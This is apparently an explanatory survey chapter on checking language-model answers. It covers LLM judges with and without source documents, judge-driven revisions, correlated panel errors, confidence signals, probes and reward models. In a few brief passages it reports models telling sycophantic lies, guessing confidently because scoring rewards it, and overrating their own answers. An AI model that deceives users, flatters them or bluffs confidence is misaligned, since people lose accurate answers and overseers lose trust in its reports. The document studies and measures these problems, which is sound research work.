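In all of these studies, the judge lacked an answer that a better-informed judge might have known. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, written by three people at a company called Hosho, deals with the harder case, in which the evidence is in a particular document. They ran the same judge with the same prompt twice on each item, once with the source material and once without, so any systematic difference in the verdicts comes from the source.

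One item was about the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A retrieval system found three passages and answered that the cost could not be determined from them. Human annotators marked this as an error. Without the passages, the judge found nothing wrong with the answer in three separate runs, which is understandable, since declining to guess is usually a good sign. When given the passages, the judge flagged the answer because one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

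The clearest measurement uses LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims with human labels for whether a document supports them. Researchers tested three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 1,100 claims from its 11 datasets. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Having the document made far more difference than the choice of judge, even though Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini Flash. The document helped in all 11 datasets. It also reduced false alarms, meaning supported claims that the judge called unsupported, from 43% to 15%.

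A judge without the source can also be too harsh. On a set of news summaries, Gemini Flash flagged 93% of the sentences that contained errors, but it also flagged 80% of the correct ones. When it was given the news article, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences, and balanced accuracy rose from 0.565 to 0.769, though it found a somewhat smaller share of the errors. The harshness probably comes from the prompt, which listed types of defect for the judge to look for, whereas Kranti and Vajjala asked for a verdict of correct or incorrect. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones may be too lenient or too harsh, and a developer can correct either bias with a new prompt without making the judge any better at telling them apart.

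Checking an answer for internal contradictions didn't help either. Adding a contradiction detector to a judge that had no source reduced the share of marked errors it found from 65% to 30%. False alarms fell too, but the judge still missed errors because a wrong claim, such as "30 days", can be consistent with the rest of the reply.

The judge needed only a small part of the source. Given just the three sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the text, it found 91% of the errors, compared with 93% when given the whole source, and raised slightly more false alarms. With no source, it raised 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer. The correct source reduced this to 7.5, but a source of about the same length from another question increased it to 20.9.

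For summaries of long documents, however, the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, perhaps because the judge couldn't find the relevant passage. For translations out of English, it reduced the share of errors found by 7 to 11 points. Some of the other figures also depend on how the researchers matched the judge's complaints to errors that humans had marked. They used a second language model for this, and under a stricter matching rule the source no longer increased the share of errors found. The LLM-AggreFact results don't depend on such matching because they compare the judge's verdict directly with a human label.

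The paper's theory is less well supported than its measurements. It draws on W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, who held that a regulator that senses only the outcome can succeed only in part. The paper listed 83 testable predictions before the experiments were run and tested 81 of them. Only 32 met the standard set in advance, although 50 went in the predicted direction, and most of the predictions about exact quantities failed. The predictions were kept in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm their dates. None of this affects the logical argument that a judge must fail on some pairs of cases. But that argument can't be used to work out how often those cases will come up in a particular task, so developers have to measure that themselves.

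### When a model acts on the feedback

Many systems send the judge's comments back to the model, which then revises its answer. This is risky if the judge doesn't have the relevant information. For example, the model may correctly answer "30 days" to a question about a shop's policy. If the judge objects because many shops allow 14, the model could replace the right answer with a wrong one.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* tested this on three tasks. The main one was instruction following, where the requests set requirements, such as length, format and keywords, that a program could check. Gemini Flash wrote feedback on smaller models' responses, the smaller models revised them, and the program scored the results. For comparison, some models received only an instruction to revise, and others received feedback from the checking program. The table shows the share of requirements met or answers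 correct after one round.

| Feedback | Instruction following | Question answering | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the source material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the source material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| No feedback, only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| The checking program's own findings | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On instruction following, revisions based on the uninformed judge's feedback fixed 90 unmet requirements but broke 331 that the responses had met. An instruction to revise without feedback fixed 98 and broke 56. In 185 of the 331 cases, the judge had complained about a requirement that the response already met. The other 146 were side effects of edits to something else. In a smaller run, the share of requirements met fell in each of three rounds, from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

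These figures need a large qualification, because on instruction following and arithmetic the uninformed judge did not see the task at all. It saw a response without the request, or a worked solution without the problem, and few developers would set up a judge like that. In a follow-up, the judge saw the user's request with the specific requirements removed, as if they were in a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). This is more realistic, since a judge that sees the conversation often doesn't see the developer's instructions. The judge's feedback still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 points, with 66 requirements broken and 28 fixed.

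The question-answering test was already realistic, because the judge had the question and lacked only the background knowledge. The judge's feedback lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, but the instruction to revise alone lowered it by 3.0 points, so most of the drop may have come from making the model change its answer. On arithmetic, that instruction was the worst option, making 69 of 265 correct solutions wrong.

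Even feedback from a judge that had the source material did not always help. On arithmetic, Gemini Flash had the full problem, but its feedback left the results slightly worse, a change within the margin of error. In the same role, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved results on all three tasks, by 7.1, 15.7 and 5.7 points. Without the source material, its feedback made results worse on all three, as Gemini's had.

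### When a reference answer misleads the judge

If the source isn't available, a judge can be given a reference answer instead. This worked well on the question-answering set in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, where each question had one correct answer. Balanced accuracy was 0.645 with the question alone, 0.852 with the background knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer. The last figure is high partly because a correct answer repeats the reference, so the judge only has to notice the match. The judge caught 88% of the wrong answers with the reference answer and 85% with the background knowledge.

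The reference did not help on the news summaries. A judge given a good human-written summary scored 0.552, about the same as when given nothing. With both the summary and the article, it scored 0.618, much worse than its 0.769 with the article alone, and false alarms rose from 31% to 70%. The judge seems to have treated a sentence as unsupported if the reference didn't contain it, even when the article did. Repeating both tests twice gave nearly the same numbers, but each test used only one dataset and one judge.

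Even when a question has a single answer, the judge may not follow the reference it is given. *Judging Against the Reference* tested 13 judges on questions where the researchers had replaced the correct reference with a false one. The judges had to grade each answer by that reference, even if they would otherwise have graded it differently. They often rejected answers that named the same person as the reference, although such cases should be trivial to grade.

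On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with references taken at random from other questions. Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 96% to 36%. GPT-5 lost less than three points on each of the four question sets. The judge's own knowledge seems to cause the loss, which almost disappeared when the replacement references were chosen to match the judge's prior beliefs. The loss was also smaller for facts that change quickly, about which the judge presumably had weaker beliefs. It should probably be smaller for the lamp shop too, since a judge is unlikely to have strong prior beliefs about the shop's refund policy.

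Prompting fixed only part of the problem. More explicit instructions to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 49 points to 34. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66 points, apparently because the reasoning gave it more chances to reject the reference, but it helped when the false references were plausible. Training for reasoning helped more than prompting for it. The reasoning version of Qwen 3 30B lost 14 points, compared with 49 for the standard version.

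It is debatable how much of this counts as failure. Many of the random references were absurd. For example, a question about the best goalkeeper could have a reference naming someone who never played football, and a human grader might well conclude that the answer key was wrong. Real answer keys also contain mistakes, as the MT-Bench references show, and Krumdick and colleagues saw judges correctly overrule a wrong reference. But a judge that overrules references relies on its own beliefs, and the reference was there to make up for gaps in those beliefs. It is most likely to overrule a correct reference when it is confidently wrong, for example about a fact that changed after its training.

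### What a stronger judge can fix

The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggests that some of these problems will go away as models improve. The same should hold for questions that a judge couldn't answer. GPT-4o got 68% of the finance questions right, and current models would probably answer more of them correctly and so grade more of them well.

This helps less than one might hope, because developers usually evaluate new models on questions that are hard for the best existing ones. If the judge is about as capable as the model it evaluates, it often can't answer the questions that the model gets wrong.

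A stronger judge is no better at spotting an error when the evidence is in a document it hasn't seen. Across the three judges in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, balanced accuracy without the document varied by only 0.022. The paper calls this a plateau over a narrow range of judges, not a hard limit. A future model might have read some of the source documents in training, but it won't have seen those that were never put online, such as some shops' terms.

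A stronger judge could decline to give a verdict in such cases. Even if the information-limit argument holds, a judge could work out that the refund period depends on the shop's terms and that it doesn't have them. A developer can allow "cannot assess" as a verdict alongside "correct" and "incorrect". The answer then remains unchecked, but nobody will count it as correct.

### Panels and shared mistakes

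Another common idea is to ask several judges and take the majority verdict. The case for it is a simple calculation. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20% of answers. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them are wrong or when all three are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104.

If three judges are each wrong on 20% of answers and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong on 10.4%. If they are always wrong on the same answers, the majority is still wrong on 20%, and the developer gains nothing by paying for the two extra judges.

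Measurements put real panels between these extremes, and often close to the bad one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine judges label about 1,000 items and calculated how strongly their errors went together. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they are wrong on exactly the same items. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

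n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because n_eff can never exceed 1/φ, which is about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A few of those 51 items may have been mislabeled, which would make the judges' errors look more correlated than they are.

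One simple way to model this correlation is to assume that the three judges on the panel share a single verdict on 39.1% of answers and err independently on the rest. The majority would then be wrong 0.391 × 20% + 0.609 × 10.4% = 14.2% of the time, though other models of the correlation would give somewhat different figures. The panel would still reduce errors, but by about 39% less than a panel of independent judges.

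Judges with different designs can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two "decision models" with three fast, inexpensive LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 rubric judgments that had human labels. The decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, choose from a fixed list of verdicts without writing any reasoning. On the 84 cases in which Jev was wrong and most confident, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time. The expected rate was 50%, based on how often they made that error on comparable items. For the Decider the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

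Using the companies' more expensive models barely changed this. They repeated 95% of Jev's confident errors and 80% of the Decider's. A panel's median verdict was never significantly better than its best single member. Letting the cheap judge decide the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to an LLM judge didn't help much either. With the inexpensive LLM judges, this gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with the cut-off chosen in hindsight. These results fit an earlier finding by Kim and colleagues, which Rao and Callison-Burch cite, that larger and more accurate models have highly correlated errors, even when they come from different companies.

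Some of these shared errors may not be errors. Among items rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about. The judges may also have lacked information that the raters had. On a set of essays by language learners, the human labels put 36% of the scores in the top two levels, but neither Jev nor any of the three LLM judges put more than about 4% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters followed conventions that weren't in the rubric. If so, this is another example of the information limit, since judges that lack the same instructions tend to err in the same direction. Their explanation is tentative, and it doesn't fit the Decider, which matched the essay labels about as well as the raters matched one another.

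A panel can also give some judges more weight than others. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, developed a way of doing this without any human labels. The method takes many pairwise comparisons from several judges and assumes that judge k prefers answer i to answer j with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)/σₖ)).

Each answer has a quality score s, and each judge has a noise value σ. If two answers are one point apart, a judge with a σ of 0.5 prefers the better one with probability 0.88, and a judge with a σ of 2 does so with probability 0.62. The method finds the scores and noise values that together best fit all the comparisons, so noisier judges have less influence on the ranking. On standard tests of generated text, it ranked answers better than a plain average of the judges did.

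A developer can use the weights to identify consistent judges, since Qian and colleagues found that the weights closely track how rarely a judge contradicts itself. This works well when the judges' mistakes are mostly noise, but it can't detect a mistake that all of them make. If the shop's policy is 14 days and every judge on the panel reliably prefers "30 days", their comparisons will be consistent and the method will treat them as reliable. To catch the error, at least one judge would have to be given the shop's terms.

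## What do a model's own probabilities and repeated answers show?

A developer can also look for evidence in the model that wrote the answer. If someone asks it ten times how long the lamp shop in Leeds allows for refunds, and it answers 30 days, 14 days, 60 days and so on, the developer can tell that it is guessing, even without knowing the shop's policy. Developers commonly get this kind of evidence in four ways, which require different access to the model.

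| Method | What it reads | Access | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | The probability the model gave to each token of its answer | Token probabilities | None, except to choose a cut-off |
| Repeated samples | Several answers to the same question | Ordinary queries | None, except to choose a cut-off |
| Stated confidence | The model's own estimate that it is right | Ordinary queries, or token probabilities for a finer score | Optional, but a few improve the estimates |
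| Activation probe | Numbers inside the model as it processes the text | The model's weights | Many answers marked right or wrong |

### The probability of the words

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains the idea with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model should give "footballer" a high probability, because its training data mentions Messi so often. After "John Smith is a", the probability is spread over many professions, and whichever one the model writes is likely to be wrong.

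The usual score for a whole answer is the geometric mean of its token probabilities:

p̄ = exp((1/T) Σ ln p(yₜ))

Here T is the number of tokens and p(yₜ) is the probability of token t, given the question and the tokens before it. Perplexity is 1/p̄, so it is low for predictable text.

Suppose the answer is "Refunds within 30 days", with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 for its four tokens. The geometric mean is 0.62. The model was unsure only of "30", which is the answer to the question. If the same number appears in a friendly reply of 20 tokens, and the other 19 have a probability of 0.9, the mean rises to 0.83. Manakul and colleagues therefore also tried scoring a sentence by its least probable token. But a sentence can then score badly because the model was unsure whether to write "refunds" or "returns", even if it was sure of the number.

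To test these scores, they had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, and annotators marked 73% of the 1,908 sentences as at least partly wrong. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are wrong, averaged over all possible cut-offs. Flagging sentences at random gives 73%, and flagging the ones with improbable words gave 83%. Probabilities from a different model, LLaMA, worked noticeably worse, which makes sense because they reflect what LLaMA learned rather than what GPT-3 learned.

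The signal also exists in fiction, where there are no outside facts to get wrong. *Lost in Stories* (2026) measured entropy in passages where generated stories contradicted themselves. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. In two models, these passages had an average entropy 12% and 19% higher than the whole text. Such a difference in averages might justify a second look at a passage, but it is too small to identify errors by itself.

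Some researchers have used perplexity as a general measure of quality. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) compared it with asking the same models for a score. On criteria about the text itself, such as fluency, perplexity correlated at 0.51 with human ratings, compared with 0.44 for the prompted scores. On a set of reasoning problems, perplexity correlated at only 0.16, while prompting with a full rubric reached 0.39. The comparison has no perplexity figure for GPT-4 Turbo, the best prompted judge, so perplexity's advantage on the text criteria was shown only against weaker judges.

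Prompting also did best on code. In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) scored 450 responses by hand and compared those scores with several automatic methods, including some based on probabilities. Large models prompted to write a verdict came closest, with correlations of 0.81 on translating code between languages and 0.69 on generating it. Perplexity measures how ordinary a text is, so a model could give a high probability to `DELETE FROM accounts;`, a very ordinary line of SQL, even though it deletes every account.

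### Asking the same question again

SelfCheckGPT, from Manakul and colleagues, is the best-known early version of repeated sampling. GPT-3 first wrote a passage at a temperature of 0, then 20 more from the same prompt at a temperature of 1, which lets the wording and the facts vary. In one variant, a language model judged whether each of the 20 samples supported each sentence of the first passage. A "yes" counted as 0, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score was the average. For example, a sentence saying that someone was born in Vienna would score 0.75 if the model answered "no" for 15 samples and "yes" for five.

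Facts the model has learned should recur across its repeated answers, while invented ones should vary. Manakul and colleagues report that comparing answers detected wrong sentences considerably better than word probabilities did. Weaker models could not do the comparison reliably, so the method also needs a capable model to compare the answers. The test was also easy by today's standards, since GPT-3 got most sentences wrong and invented many passages entirely.

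For questions with short answers, a developer can count how often the model gives each answer. The self-consistency method samples several worked solutions and takes the most common final answer. The share of samples that give that answer is a rough measure of confidence.

Counting gets harder when the same answer can appear in different words. Kuhn and colleagues dealt with this in 2023 by grouping answers with the same meaning before measuring how much they vary, and Farquhar and colleagues developed the method in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. A second model typically does the grouping, by checking whether each of two answers implies the other. "30 days" and "you have thirty days" go together, and "two weeks" does not. Semantic entropy is then

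H = −Σ p · ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group and the sum runs over the groups. Suppose ten samples about the lamp shop give seven answers of 30 days, two of 14 and one of 60:

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 ≈ 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Ten answers with different meanings would give an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, and ten answers with the same meaning would give 0.

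The calculation doesn't use the shop's actual policy. If the policy is 14 days and all ten samples are "30 days", the entropy is still zero, even though every answer is wrong. This could easily happen, because 30 days is a common refund period and the model may default to it when it has no information about the shop. High entropy is a good reason to distrust an answer, but low entropy shows only that the model would give the same answer again.

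### Errors that come back every time

This matters more if models often repeat their errors, and recent studies suggest that training for chat makes them do so more often. A developer first trains a base model to continue text, then uses post-training to turn it into an assistant, partly with rewards based on people's preferences. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on about 22,000 factual questions, before and after post-training, and counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers with a mean token probability of at least 0.95. The base models made between 38 and 104 of these errors, and the post-trained versions made between 560 and 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times.

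That increase sounds worse than it is, because the post-trained models were also confident far more often when they were right. The paper's counts can be turned into the share of high-confidence answers that were correct:

| Model | High-confidence answers that were right, base model | The same, after post-training | All answers that were right, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 96% | 75% | 42% |
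| Qwen3 8B | 97% | 74% | 38% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 97% | 89% | 46% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 97% | 89% | 48% |
| Qwen3 14B | 96% | 77% | 43% |

After post-training, answers with a high probability were still right much more often than the average answer. But if a developer had accepted every answer with a probability above 0.95, one in four of the accepted answers would have been wrong with some models, compared with about one in 30 with their base versions.

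Sampling again did not expose most of these errors. Huang and colleagues drew ten more answers at a temperature of 0.7 for each confident error, and in 68.4% of cases the post-trained models kept producing the same false name. They also report that semantic entropy stopped working after post-training. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, fell from 0.78 in the base models to 0.51, where 0.5 is chance level. The confident errors can't explain all of this drop, because they made up only 5–16% of the post-trained models' errors. If the 0.51 covers all the answers, the models must also have repeated many errors that they gave lower probabilities.

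These models have 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the leading models of 2026 may behave differently. Outsiders mostly can't see those models' token probabilities, but they can repeat the sampling part of the test. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran four models several times on 200 questions, as agents that take a series of steps. Runs that followed the same steps were more often correct overall, but for three of the four models they were less often correct on the 36 hardest questions. Models behaved consistently on a hard question in 61 cases, and automatic grading marked 52 of these as wrong. About 30% of those 52 were right answers in a different form, which leaves about 36 real errors.

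The hard questions were defined as the ones that the models mostly got wrong, so a high error rate on them is expected. But consistency also no longer helped to identify the correct answers among them, and these are the questions where a warning would be most useful to a developer.

A model can also be highly certain of a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly under other conditions. *HACK* (2025) looked at wrong answers to such questions and found that between 9% and 43% had high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. Semantic entropy was one of the measures, so the problem is not limited to token probabilities.

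Rewording the question catches some errors that repeated sampling misses. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that recur under every phrasing from those that disappear when the question is reworded without changing its meaning. If a rewording produces the right answer, the model had the knowledge but didn't use it in response to the first prompt. A developer without an answer key would see only that the two answers differ, which is still a reason to check them. For errors that persist under every rewording, *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) concludes that measuring uncertainty is not enough, and suggests removing unreliable training data or checking the answer against outside knowledge.

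### Asking the model how sure it is

A developer can also ask the model for its confidence. Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch. To calculate it, the developer groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 35 right (70%), then gives another 50 at 60% confidence and gets 30 right (60%). The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the expected calibration error is 0.1.

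The second property is whether the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. A model that is right 65% of the time and assigns 65% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check.

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) found that the answer probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were poorly calibrated. Researchers at Anthropic got much better results with larger models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). They tested models of up to 52 billion parameters, and the largest ones were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The format mattered a lot, and both accuracy and calibration dropped when one option was "none of the above".

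"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested open questions by having a model write an answer and then judge whether that answer was true or false. The probability the model gave to "true", which the paper calls P(True), was the confidence score. This score separated right from wrong answers on trivia, arithmetic, word problems and programming, and worked better in larger models. It improved again when the model saw several of its other attempts before judging one. Calibration was best when the prompt included worked examples, which require known answers. The models also tended to overrate the plausibility of their own answers, much like LLM judges that prefer their own writing.

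Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict the probability that they would answer a question correctly, given only the question. They call this P(IK), for "I know". The training target was the share of a model's sampled answers that were correct, so a question it got right in six attempts out of ten had a target of 0.6. This training requires a large set of questions with known answers. The trained models predicted well on similar questions. On unfamiliar tasks, they could partly tell which ones they would manage, but the probabilities they gave were badly off. P(IK) rose when the prompt included source material that answered the question, even though the models had trained only on questions without such material. A model with this skill should therefore give a low estimate for the lamp shop's refund question, and a higher one once it has the shop's terms.

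Kadavath and colleagues had already noticed that training on human preferences worsened calibration. They could mostly repair it on several tests by adjusting the temperature, which makes all the probabilities less extreme. Huang and colleagues found a similar loss, with calibration error rising from 0.017 to 0.264 in Mistral Nemo. But a temperature adjustment mainly rescales confidence and does little to change how answers rank. It can lower an unjustified 95% to a more accurate 75%, but a model that was equally confident in its right and wrong answers will still be equally confident in both.

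### Reading the model's internal activity

Probes like those Girrbach and colleagues trained on judges also work on the answering model. A researcher runs the model on many questions with known answers, records its activations (the numbers it computes internally) at some layer, and marks each answer right or wrong. The researcher then trains the probe, often just a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the mark. The probe can estimate the probability that a new answer is wrong with almost no extra computation.

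So far, probes mostly haven't beaten the other methods, even though the activations they read contain more information than the output. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested seven models and found that plain output confidence detected errors better than probes in every model with more than 410 million parameters. The probe's one advantage was that it can give a warning before the model has written a word, when there are no output probabilities to read. An attempt to correct errors by pushing the activations in the direction that the probe associated with truth failed in all seven models, so the probe had picked up something that accompanies errors but doesn't control them.

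*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that probes performed near chance on data unlike their training data, even when the tasks had a similar structure. Elaborate detectors did no better than simple ones. Probes probably fail on new data because they learn any pattern that predicts the training labels, and a pattern such as "answers about minor politicians are usually wrong" does not help with chemistry questions.

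*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports more encouraging results. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of five kinds of truth also worked on the other four. It did poorly on sycophantic lies, where a model tells users what they want to hear, but a probe trained on all the kinds of example worked on all of them. Broad training data therefore seems to help a good deal, though it is harder to know in advance whether the data is broad enough for what users will ask.

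When a model lies, it may still represent the truth internally, and a probe can find the conflict, but a model that has learned a false fact may have no such conflict. Huang and colleagues traced how Mistral 7B formed its confident answers layer by layer. Right and wrong answers developed in nearly the same way, with no early sign of error. They used a fixed projection onto the vocabulary rather than a trained probe, so a probe might still find a difference.

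### Why models guess

The simplest way for a model to express low confidence is to answer "I don't know". Most tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Developers who use such tests to choose between models, or who train models on similar rewards, will end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues (2025) made this argument, as did Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests models, when it introduced a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers.

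In general, if a wrong answer loses c points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). The threshold is 50% with a one-point penalty and 75% with a three-point penalty. Suppose again that 60% of small shops allow 30 days. With the one-point penalty, a model that answers "30 days" scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, so guessing still helps. With the three-point penalty, it scores 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 on average, so it should answer "I don't know" instead.

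A developer can also reward a model for accurate confidence. One option is to have the model state a probability q with each answer and subtract (q − y)² from its reward, where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model has a 60% chance of being right but states 100%, its average penalty is 0.4. If it states 60%, the average penalty is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, the lowest possible. This method works only on training questions with known answers, because the penalty depends on y.

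Huang and colleagues instead changed preference training, which normally keeps widening the gap between the probabilities of preferred and rejected answers, even when the model has little knowledge to support either. They capped this gap based on how uncertain the model was. In Mistral 7B, this cut confident errors by up to 35% compared with the standard method, while the model did about as well on general reasoning tests. Five fixes applied after training, including cautious prompts and self-correction, cut confident errors by at most about 8%.

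*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, shows how much current models still guess. It started with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. A right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining to answer scores zero. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one on its difficult questions.

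Artificial Analysis also reports what it calls the hallucination rate, which its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it can't give the right answer, not how often it is wrong overall.

OpenAI's models improved on this measure in 2026 and then worsened somewhat. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that the rate had dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, all at maximum effort. Google's models guess much less. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon,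 compared with 50% for Claude Opus 5.5.

For someone who has just received an answer, the more useful figure is how often the model is right when it answers. This can be calculated from the published scores, leaving out partial answers, but only approximately because the scores are rounded.

| Model | Right, of 100 questions | Wrong, of 100 questions | Share of its answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
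| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 96% |

Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly by a wide margin. Its hallucination rate works out to about 57%, but there are few questions it can't answer correctly and might guess on. Gemini 4 Argon gets far fewer questions right, but the fact that it answered is better evidence that the answer is correct. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm an error does. With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, Fable has the highest score. Once a wrong answer does about three times as much harm as a right one does good, Gemini 4 Carbon overtakes it.

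## How does a reward model score an answer?

A reward model predicts whether people would like an answer, based on choices people have already made between other answers. Developers often want this prediction because a language model's own probabilities show how sure it is, not whether people would like its answer.

### From choices to scores

The comparisons used to train a reward model traditionally come from paid annotators, who read a question with two answers and mark the better one. Software or an LLM judge can also choose the better answer. Each comparison records only which answer won, but the reward model has to score a single answer without comparing it to another.

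The usual solution is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is the formula that Qian and colleagues used for panels of judges, without the noise value for each judge. The chance of people preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores r:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the predicted probability that people prefer A is 0.69. The loss, which training is meant to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the annotator chose B, it is −ln 0.31 = 1.17, and training changes the scores more. Over many comparisons, chosen answers end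 up with higher scores than rejected ones.

Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability and loss as 1.2 and 0.4, so a score can't be interpreted by itself. A developer who wants to block bad answers must first find out what scores good answers to similar questions receive.

Developers build a scalar reward model, which outputs a single number, by replacing the part of an existing language model that predicts the next token with a layer that produces the score. They then train the whole model on the comparisons. Scoring takes little compute because the model only processes the answer, without generating any text.

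### Where a reward model's knowledge comes from

When a reward model scores a new answer, its only input is the question and the answer. The score otherwise depends on its base model, which is the language model it started as, and on the annotators' labels it was trained on. For the lamp shop in Leeds, it will give "30 days" the same score whether the period in the shop's terms is 30 days or 14.

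Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many reward models for their benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, to see how much the base model and the labels matter. On mathematics, the base model mattered most. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B, which is good at mathematics, beat others built on Llama models ten times as large. In other areas, the labels made a clear difference. One set of labeled comparisons helped with safety and with recognizing off-topic answers, another helped with factual accuracy, and combining them gave the best average score for every base model.

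Creative writing shows what labels can add when there is no right answer. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) used stories from a Reddit forum where people respond to writing prompts, and took its labels from readers' upvotes instead of paid annotators' choices. The researchers made 43,827 pairs of stories for training and 2,480 for testing, and tried to rule out explanations for the votes other than quality. For example, the winning story had to be the later post, so that it hadn't had more time to collect votes. Winners were also longer in 65% of pairs, so the researchers discarded pairs until shorter stories won as often as longer ones.

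The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the readers on 73% of the test pairs. A scalar reward model built on Llama 8B reached 78%, while Llama 3.1 8B reached only 58% as an untrained judge. Careful filtering of the training data mattered more than its quantity. Small reward models trained on much larger but less filtered sets stopped improving at 65–70%, and the one trained without the length correction strongly favored longer stories.

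This is good evidence that a model trained on the labels learns to predict votes on that forum, but weaker evidence that it learns to recognize good writing. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked crowd workers to compare the stories the reward model scored highest and lowest among each 64. The workers chose the higher-scored story only 56.4% of the time. On five other writing benchmarks, which consist largely of edited and machine-written texts, the reward model scored between 47% and 67%, and four of the five scores were within four points of guessing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also old by now, so a current judge might do better without any training on these labels.

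### What annotators' choices leave out

Suppose ten annotators compare two answers and seven choose A. The loss is lowest when the reward model predicts a 0.7 probability that an annotator prefers A, which requires a score difference of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The seven may have wanted a short answer while the other three needed more detail, or all ten may have found the answers nearly equal and chosen almost at random. The reward model learns the same difference in both cases. If a developer then trains a language model to earn the highest score, it will learn to write the short answer even for people who need more detail.

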